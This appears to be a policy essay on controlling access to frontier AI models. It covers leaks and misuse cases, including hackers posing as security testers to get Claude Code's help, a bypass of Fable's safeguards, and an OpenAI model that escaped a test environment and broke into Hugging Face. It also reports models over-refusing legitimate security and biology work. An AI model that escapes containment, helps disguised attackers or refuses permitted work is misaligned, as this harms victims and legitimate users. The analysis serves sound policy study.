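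Lindner's argument holds in a broader form, because an owner that counts only its customers will underestimate how many people could leak access. Contractors, cloud staff and the owner's own employees may also be able to use the model. Lindner said that companies should limit who can access their most important systems. In this case, revoking the vendors' permission to use Mythos would probably have helped more than removing ten companies from Glasswing.

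The incident does not show that China has breached the model, although Lindner also concluded that it must have done so already if a random online forum had access. Pia Hüsch, of the British think tank RUSI, was more careful, telling Hart that the incident illustrates how many people might be able to get access without sophisticated methods. A state's hackers could presumably have made the same guess, but they would still have needed a vendor's login, and nobody has published evidence that they got one.

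### The changes to Grok's instructions

xAI failed to control who could modify Grok, its chatbot that answers questions publicly on the social network X. VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the company's statement that someone made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, including in replies to unrelated questions.

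xAI already required a review of prompt changes, but whoever made this one circumvented it, as Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) points out that xAI did not disclose who was responsible. The company's account also leaves the method unclear. The editor may have held a permission that let them skip the review, used a shortcut meant for emergencies, or exploited a fault in the software. Each would need a different repair.

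Users noticed because the replies were public and very strange. The change seems to have lasted about a day, since xAI wrote that the incident happened "yesterday", though it did not say when it fixed the problem. Nobody has published a count of the affected replies. The change caused harm because Grok inserted inflammatory political claims into unrelated conversations that many people could read.

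*xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that xAI blamed the same unauthorized change for an answer in which Grok doubted the accepted number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. If xAI was right, an instruction about one political topic also changed answers about another, and a reviewer who tested only the first topic would have missed this.

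In a similar incident in February 2025, Grok's prompt briefly included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk, xAI's owner, or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, who led engineering at xAI, blamed an employee and said the company restored the old prompt as soon as users began pointing out the problem, according to *xAI blames Grok's obsession with white genocide on an 'unauthorized modification'*. Three months later, someone again changed the live prompt without approval.

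After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also promised a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock for problems that automatic systems miss. It began publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, with a record of changes.

Publishing the prompt lets outsiders catch a bad change that went through the normal process. It is less useful against someone who can edit the live prompt directly, because that person could leave the public copy unchanged. Catching such an edit would require software to compare the prompt on the server with the approved version every time Grok loaded it, much as a server checks a model's signature before running it. xAI described its new checks too briefly for outsiders to know whether they include this comparison.

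Approved changes can also go wrong. *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that xAI had to undo more changes to Grok's prompt in July 2025. This time xAI did not blame an unauthorized edit. A second reviewer might have spotted the problem, but only by judging the prompt's text or testing Grok's answers.

### Meta's LLaMA

Meta placed similar trust in the users of its language model LLaMA, but gave them much more. It announced the model on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion weights. Researchers at universities, public bodies, charities and company laboratories could apply for it. Meta considered each application separately and licensed the model for noncommercial research only.

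Approved applicants downloaded the weights as files. This helped research because they could inspect the model's inner workings and fine-tune it on their own computers without asking Meta each time. But Meta had real control over access only before the download. Afterwards it relied on the licence, which set out the permitted uses but could not prevent others.

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down. The weights took up about 235 gigabytes, small enough to fit on a cheap portable drive. Nobody has publicly established who posted the link, or whether that person was an approved researcher or had obtained the files from one.

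The leak became known immediately because someone posted the link in public. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but defended how it had released the model. It sent legal notices to websites that offered copies or tools for downloading them. The notices made the files slightly harder to find, but could not remove them from anyone's computer.

Within weeks of the leak, programmers had the smaller versions of LLaMA running on ordinary laptops. Meta had not trained the original LLaMA to refuse harmful requests, so downloaders had no refusals to remove. In June, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta with concerns about spam, fraud, malware and harassment. Their concerns were reasonable for a capable model with no safeguards, but no major attack has been publicly traced to the leaked files. Researchers and hobbyists did a great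 deal of harmless work with them.

Even excellent vetting could have failed. If Meta had approved 1,000 people and 999 of them had never shared the files, the remaining person could still have given them to everyone else. Meta could not revoke access to the copies or see what people asked them.

In July 2023, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, to almost anyone who accepted its licence, including most businesses. The leak had shown that limiting the weights to approved researchers was impractical, but Meta had favoured open research before LLaMA and might have released Llama 2 this widely anyway.

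### The search for restrictions that worked

The best evidence that a restriction worked would be a case in which a model's owner refused or cut off someone who then attempted the same attack by other means. Investigators could compare what that person planned with what they managed without the model. No public case appears to fit, but a few come close.

At a conference in Singapore in April 2026, a member of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for its Mythos model, and Anthropic refused. The New York Times reported the following month that US officials thought it almost certain the Chinese government had directed the request. China's embassy in Washington denied any connection. The refusal kept the applicant from getting the model from Anthropic, but nobody has shown what the applicant would have done with it, and a defender might have made the same request.

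The evidence that an attack was real is better in a case that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Hackers whom the company linked to the Chinese state used its programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. They got the model to help by posing as employees of a security firm who were testing defences. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, and banned accounts as it identified them.

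The bans presumably interrupted the campaign, because the hackers had relied on Claude for most of the work. But some of the break-ins had already happened, and Anthropic did not rule out that the hackers returned under other names. The case also shows why identity checks have some value. The hackers only had to tell the model that they were security testers, while an applicant to Anthropic's current verification programme has to support that claim with documents.

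After the attack, three House committee chairmen asked executives to testify at a hearing in December 2025 (House Committee on Homeland Security, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony*, 2025). One of them, Andrew Garbarino, wrote that the incident showed what state-backed hackers could do even when providers maintain strong safeguards and respond rapidly to signs of misuse (Washington Examiner, *House committee invites Anthropic CEO to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*). He was right that the response didn't prevent the attack, but nobody can say how much damage the bans avoided without a comparable campaign in which the provider failed to act.

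Owners of hosted models can at least withdraw access, which Meta could not do with LLaMA. In June 2026 Anthropic cut off every customer of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government order barred foreigners from using them, and it restored access over the following weeks. The shutdown showed that access can be withdrawn, but not how well this works against misuse, since nearly all the customers were honest.

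### What the cases have in common, and what stays unreported

| | Mythos Preview | Grok, May 2025 | LLaMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who was trusted | A contractor's worker who helped evaluate models | Unknown; xAI did not say who made the change | Researchers whom Meta approved |
| What failed | Apparently authorization, since a vendor's login worked for a model it should not have reached | The review of prompt changes, which someone circumvented | Control after download, which consisted only of a licence |
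| How it came to light | A member of the group talked to a reporter | Users saw strange replies on X | Someone posted a public link |
| How long it lasted | At least two weeks | About a day | Permanently |
| Known harm | No reported attack | Inflammatory political claims in public replies | Copies without any controls, but no major attack traced to them |
| What the owner changed | No announced change to vendors' access | Published prompts, extra checks and constant monitoring | Legal notices, then an open release of the next version |
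| Whether the owner could undo it | Yes, except for answers already given | Yes, except for replies people had already read | No |

In all three failures, someone who already had some access, or who obtained files from someone who did, went further than the owner intended. None of them required breaking strong encryption or inventing a new kind of attack. Stricter checks on applicants' identities would probably have made little difference in the first two cases, but might have delayed the Meta leak.

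Outsiders learned of all three failures before the owner announced anything. Companies that sell access to a model have little reason to publicise a leak that nobody else has noticed. The Mythos group also made itself easy to discover by showing its access to a journalist. A spy or a criminal would have kept quiet, so public reports may omit the most harmful failures. They probably also omit many improper modifications, because few models answer strangers in public as Grok does. If someone tampered with the hospital's diagnostic model, only the hospital's clinicians would see the results.

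Successful restrictions are even harder to identify than failed ones. A refused applicant may give up, use a weaker model or buy a relay account, and the model's owner usually never finds out which of these happened. Even if the police later arrest that person for an attack, they may not know about the application, and the owner may keep its records confidential.

An invented example shows how far this could distort the record. In the earlier illustration, vetting rejected 90 malicious applicants and admitted ten. Suppose the public has a 20% chance of learning about misuse by each admitted person, and a 1% chance of learning about each attack that a rejection prevented. On average, the public would hear of two failures and about one success, even though vetting had stopped nine in ten malicious applicants.

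The number of news reports can mislead too. Most articles about Mythos repeat a single Bloomberg story, so they don't confirm it independently, and details change in the retelling. Tom's Hardware reports that the contractor shared the model with colleagues, while most accounts describe members of an online forum. OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, combines the leak with the separate fact that US agencies were using Mythos, and its full title places the unauthorized access in the US government. Its summary is labeled as AI-generated. Someone who counted such entries without reading the original reports could easily record a breach of a government system that nobody has reported.

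## Expert judgement and the record of who is shut out

An access restriction also fails when it keeps out someone who would have used the model well. These failures rarely reach the news. When a model refuses a scientist's question, the scientist usually rewords it or does the work by hand, and nobody records the lost time.

Nobody appears to have published a survey of security workers, biologists or independent researchers on how often AI companies refuse or delay them. The available evidence comes from counts of refused requests in tests, companies' figures on false blocks, and reports of how long people waited.

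### How often models refuse legitimate work

For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All the prompts came from defenders, so an ideal model would have refused none. The three models in the study refused 291, or 12.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused most often (19.5%), followed by GPT-4o (10.2%) and Llama 3.3 (6.6%).

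The researchers counted vague, general advice as a refusal, so the share of flat refusals was lower than 12.2%. All three models date from 2024, so their refusal rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The differences between tasks are more informative. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening a system against attack and 34.3% of those about analysing malware, but none of those about reading logs.

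Prompts containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 30.5% of the time, and other prompts 11.2%. Those rates imply that only about 5% of the prompts contained such words and that roughly 250 of the 291 refusals came from prompts without them, so removing a few trigger words from a filter would not have prevented most of the refusals.

The models refused defenders' prompts more often when they mentioned authorization (21.8%) than when they didn't (11.6%). When the researchers reworded refused prompts to leave out the claim of permission, the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell to 13.7%. Some of that drop may be chance, since a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it on a second try.

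There was some reason to distrust these claims, since the hackers who misused Claude Code in 2025 made similar ones. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) concludes that a stated purpose can help sort requests but does not independently prove who the user is. Trusted access programmes ask for such proof, but Campbell and colleagues did not test whether verified accounts are refused less often.

Biologists seem to face higher refusal rates. For LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, 14 specialists wrote 61 routine research tasks and 46 that imitated threats. When asked directly to do the routine tasks, models refused 7% to 74% of them, depending on the model. The range for the imitation threats was 1% to 62%, and LatchBio found that models refused legitimate research more often than the threats. The specialists chose the tasks to probe refusals, so the rates do not measure how often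 working biologists are refused.

According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic accepted many false blocks in biology rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months. It released Fable 5 in June with almost all biology questions blocked. An update in August cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. People could then ask about lab results and symptoms, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Fable 5 therefore remained unusable for professional biology research, which Anthropic planned to support through trusted access.

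The 85% comes without a count of requests, so it can't be converted into a number of people. The blocks did lose Anthropic some goodwill. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the blocks.

### Waits, lost access and hidden limits

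*Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, from the technology services company WWT, reports that some applicants to Anthropic's and OpenAI's cybersecurity programmes heard back within a business day. Applicants who waited longer or gave up are less likely to appear in such an account. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes its average waiting time or the share of applicants it rejects.

Before Anthropic had a formal application process for Mythos, access depended more on negotiation. Axios reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying the company for Mythos Preview. Lobbying favours organisations with contacts and spare staff. Even the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to wait. The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reports that the agency had Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months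 after the model's release. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models.

Approved users can lose access by mistake. SentiSense's *OpenAI Pauses Model Training and Revokes Access Amid Growing Cybersecurity Concerns* summarises a TechCrunch report that five researchers lost their places in OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. OpenAI attributed this to a technical error on its side. A researcher who builds a project around one model has no protection against such an error.

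A model's refusal to help does the most harm during an attack. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*, Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, and the model refused. Staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights, which delayed their response. Because Hugging Face hosts such models, it could switch faster than most victims could.

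Fable 5 originally gave weaker help to people developing advanced language models, who had no way of knowing that Anthropic had restricted them. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) describes the outcry that followed. Anthropic apologised and made the limit visible, but kept it. A user who sees a refusal can complain or try another model, but a researcher who unknowingly gets a worse answer may publish a wrong conclusion about what the model can do.

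### The export order of June 2026

A government imposed the largest exclusion on record. The dates below come mainly from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and, for OpenAI's model, from Quartz (2026).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order that sets up a voluntary government review of powerful models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of Glasswing partners |
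| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic withdraws them from everyone |
| 26 June | The government lets a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 customers |
| 30 June | The government lifts the export controls on both Anthropic models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI starts releasing GPT-5.6 Sol to the public |

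Fable was unavailable for 19 days, and most people waited 13 days for Sol. The limit on Mythos 5 has no clear end date. Lifting the export controls did not give foreign partners immediate access, because Anthropic was still coordinating its expansion with the government. On 9 July only some US organisations had the model. By September at least one foreign body, ENISA, also had access.

The two companies' restrictions also had different legal bases, since Anthropic received a binding order and OpenAI agreed to a request. In practice, OpenAI's customers may not have noticed the difference. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a small group of partners whose participation OpenAI had "shared with the government". Park's *The Federal Gate* quotes a blunter memo in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer". The approved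 customers' names are still not public, so outsiders cannot check what those customers had in common.

### Why an interface cannot easily check nationality

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so the only way it could comply immediately was to cut off everyone.

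An AI service usually has a customer's email address, payment card and internet address. An internet address gives a rough location, which is weak evidence of citizenship, so the service can't tell a French engineer in Chicago from an American colleague. A photo ID may not help either, since an ordinary US driving licence does not prove citizenship.

Access is harder to restrict for business accounts. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warns clients that foreign staff can reach a controlled model indirectly, through internal tools, agents or any software that passes requests to it. US export law can treat such use as an export even if it happens in an American office. If a company's software automatically selects the newest model, the company could break the rule without anyone deciding to.

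Suppose the hospital's viewing software sends every scan to an outside model with a single API key, so the model's owner sees one American customer. To enforce a nationality rule, the hospital would have to record each clinician's citizenship and attach it to every request, and the owner would have to trust that information. If an agent prepares a summary for a team of ten, one of them Canadian, the request has no single user whose nationality anyone could check.

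The rule would mostly stop people who obey it, because a determined foreign user could still rent an American's account or buy access through a relay.

### What the government and its critics argued

The government gave little public explanation. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Louise Marie Hurel, in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, quotes the government's broad justification of concern about technologies essential to national security. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports more specific worries that China might gain access to Mythos and that Amazon had found a way past Fable's safeguards.

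Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with public weights, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back on sale, but outside specialists who saw Amazon's findings or an analysis of them also thought the findings were unremarkable.

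Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook and the most prominent critic, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Nearly 150 security leaders signed it. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he says that Fable could write a *proof of concept*, a demonstration that a flaw is real, which defenders use every day. He says only the Mythos models could turn these into fully automatic attacks. He also thought the order would help China, because its hackers were already collecting flaws while American defenders had lost their best tools.

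Stamos told reporters that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" believed the order had a factual basis, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). The letter cannot support such a broad claim, because its signers chose to sign and nobody polled the rest of the industry. Stamos also works for an AI security company. His technical argument is stronger, at least for Fable, but it is weaker for Mythos 5, which the order also covered and which he agreed could do more.

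A government that hears of a way past a new model's safeguards may not know for days whether it is serious. It could reasonably suspend the model for everyone for a short time while it investigates, because it can restore access later but cannot undo an attack. This reasoning does not support a ban on foreigners, because a bypass works equally well for an American criminal.

Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help write standards and report malicious activity to the government in return for the US lifting the controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but the classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, had predicted in June that any fix would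 make the model less useful to defenders.

OpenAI cooperated but objected to the arrangement becoming permanent. It argued in its announcement that such a process "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". It accepted a temporary limit because it thought this was the surest route to a public release within weeks, which turned out to be right.

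### Leaving the choice to companies

Companies can vet users with information that nobody else has, because they test the model and see how people use it. They can also adjust its safeguards quickly, as Anthropic did for biology within two months. And they can judge applicants by their work, so a company can approve a Brazilian hospital's security team and reject an American fraudster, where a rule based on nationality would do the opposite.

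The main objection concerns the companies' incentives. Axios points out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI appear careful while they sell their most powerful capabilities. It also lets them influence competition, since a security firm with Mythos may find flaws that a rival without it cannot find. The hidden limit on AI researchers is a troubling example because it affected people who might build competing models. A rejected applicant can apply again but cannot appeal to an independent body.

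### Letting governments set the terms

Governments may know from their intelligence agencies which groups are planning attacks, and they are accountable for harm to people who never bought the product. They can also apply one rule to every company, so that a careful developer does not lose customers to a careless one. Even Anthropic, which objected to the June order, wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

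Hurel's argument is mostly about process. The European Union can also demand access to a model for evaluation, but it does so under published legal powers. The American executive order uses a classified threshold, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or why. She expects that deciding access this way will make rules differ between companies, shut out other countries, and make it hard for a company negotiating alone to resist government pressure. OpenAI, for example, was discussing whether the government should own part of the company while officials were deciding when it could release Sol.

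As a remedy, she proposes published criteria for who counts as trusted, with limits on the duration and scope of any access. She asks, for example, whether the 30 days allowed for government review are what a security test needs or just what the parties could agree on. Formal standards take years, so she suggests starting with minimum rules on disclosure.

Chai K. Toh and Vasu Raj Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation USA made a more detailed proposal in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, published in September 2026. They want regulating bodies, such as national AI safety institutes, to place each system in one of three tiers and run the access rules for each tier.

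| Tier | Who may use it | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Anyone, anonymously if they wish | Public |
| Exploration | Researchers and businesses, with more checks as capability rises | Public or restricted |
| Frontier | Vetted organisations and purposes, with full records of use | Not public |

A regulator would score a system from 1 to 3 on its capability (*C*), its autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its intended use and safety record (*S*). The highest score decides the tier:

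T = max(*C*, *A*, *D*, *S*).

A developer therefore could not move a powerful model into the lowest tier by calling it educational. But the same rule can be too strict. Any system that a company offers for operational use in aviation scores 3 for its intended use, so a modest program that drafts an airline's maintenance schedule would need the same kind of access as the most capable model. Regulators would need a way to make exceptions.

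Toh and Jain admit that the scheme concentrates power, depends on a science of evaluation that is still new, and needs countries to cooperate. Some developers will publish the weights of powerful models anyway. Toh and Jain expect the scheme to make such releases rarer and more expensive, but not to end them.

### Open access with safeguards for everyone

The people who most need help with security are often unlikely to be on any list of approved users. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used piece of software has no compliance department, and a rural hospital has no one to lobby Anthropic. Both could use a public model with good safeguards without applying for access. Offering a public model also avoids having to decide whom to trust, which neither companies nor governments have shown they can do reliably.

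OpenAI describes how such safeguards can work together. Classifiers check the model's output as it is generated. If they detect a problem in a high-risk case, generation can pause while a larger model reads the conversation. Repeated warnings can lead to a review of the whole account, which may reveal a pattern that no single request would show.

Anthropic makes Fable's classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a small bypass exposes only harmless abilities. Because one setting has to suit everyone, widening this *safety margin* stops more defenders as well as more attackers.

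In practice, both companies combine safeguards for the public with special access for approved users. The remaining dispute is mainly about who grants that access and whether a rejected applicant can challenge the decision. Published criteria and an outside appeal process would improve a company's or a government's programme, and neither would have hindered defenders in June.

### Privacy and identity checks

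An identity check creates a record that someone might steal or misuse. A passport scan is useful to thieves, and a face is harder to replace than a password. The risk grows if the company also stores the person's questions, because a security researcher's questions might reveal an unpatched flaw and a journalist's might reveal a source. Some people will avoid a service that links their name to everything they type, even if they have done nothing wrong. A rule restricting access by nationality would extend the problem to every customer, because the company would have to check Americans to exclude foreigners.

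Supporters can reply that only the most dangerous abilities need such checks. Toh and Jain's lowest tier allows anonymous use, and Fable's ordinary users can get most answers without special approval. A separate verification company could also examine the passport and send the model's owner only the result. The owner would then hold less personal data that a breach could expose, though someone would still need to be able to link the account to a person to investigate misuse.

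Keeping records of use has drawbacks too. Anthropic acknowledged that its 30-day retention rule for Fable "carries real costs for us with customers". Anthropic and OpenAI are both working with business customers on ways to detect misuse that better protect customers' privacy. Neither company has published how many people declined an identity check for privacy reasons, so the extent of these drawbacks is unknown.

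### Whether open-weight models make restriction pointless

If anyone can download a model that is nearly as good, restricting the best one may only inconvenience honest people. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that attempts at control are futile and that policy should concentrate on defence. His example, the escaped OpenAI model, shows that a developer can lose control of its own system during a test, but it is weak evidence about whether checks on customers work.

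Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, argues from the defenders' side that attackers can choose an open model that rarely refuses or modify one so that it stops refusing, while defenders at large companies usually depend on cloud models that follow the provider's rules. Talos also claims that state-backed hackers moved to their own models after providers banned them, but gives no numbers. If that is right, the bans did not stop the hackers, though they may have left them with weaker tools.

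It is uncertain how far open models lag behind the best closed ones. The gap is often put at some months, but RUSI's commentary calls the evidence for that figure contested and offers no estimate of its own. It finds that the gap in cybersecurity has narrowed sharply, though closed models are still better at the most difficult kinds of exploitation.

A single figure for how far open models lag would hide large differences between tasks. The lag was zero for the flaws in Amazon's report, since Kimi K2.7 could already find them, so blocking Fable from that work gave defenders no protection. No public test shows that an open model has caught up on the automatic attacks that Stamos attributed to Mythos. The argument that restriction is pointless is therefore convincing for Fable's borderline abilities but much less convincing for Mythos's abilities.

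A lead of several months can be valuable if defenders use it. Suppose a software company has 900 serious flaws that a new model could find, and it fixes 150 a month. With a six-month lead, it could fix them all before attackers had a similar model. With three months, half would remain. If it could fix only 30 a month, even a six-month lead would leave 720. Customers also have to install the fixes, and many do so slowly.

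A defender who cannot get the model does not benefit from the lead. At 150 fixes a month, the company would make about 95 fewer fixes during a 19-day suspension if it depended entirely on the suspended model. The real loss in June was probably smaller, because customers could still use Opus 4.8 and other companies' models. But a company that waits five months for approval has only one month of a six-month lead left to prepare.

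Open models can also reduce the harm that refusals do. Talos suggests a gateway that detects when a cloud model refuses a request and sends the request to an open model that the organisation controls. Hugging Face did much the same by hand. Rerouting requests gives defenders an answer in an emergency, but it also lets a dishonest employee get around the provider's refusals, so the organisation would need its own rules about who may use the open model.

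Delay may help less in biology than in software. A software company can release a fix in days, but a vaccine or a better system for screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences takes much longer. A few months' lead would help only if governments and laboratories had already begun preparing. But a biological attack could do far more harm than most software flaws, so even a short delay might justify turning away some legitimate researchers.
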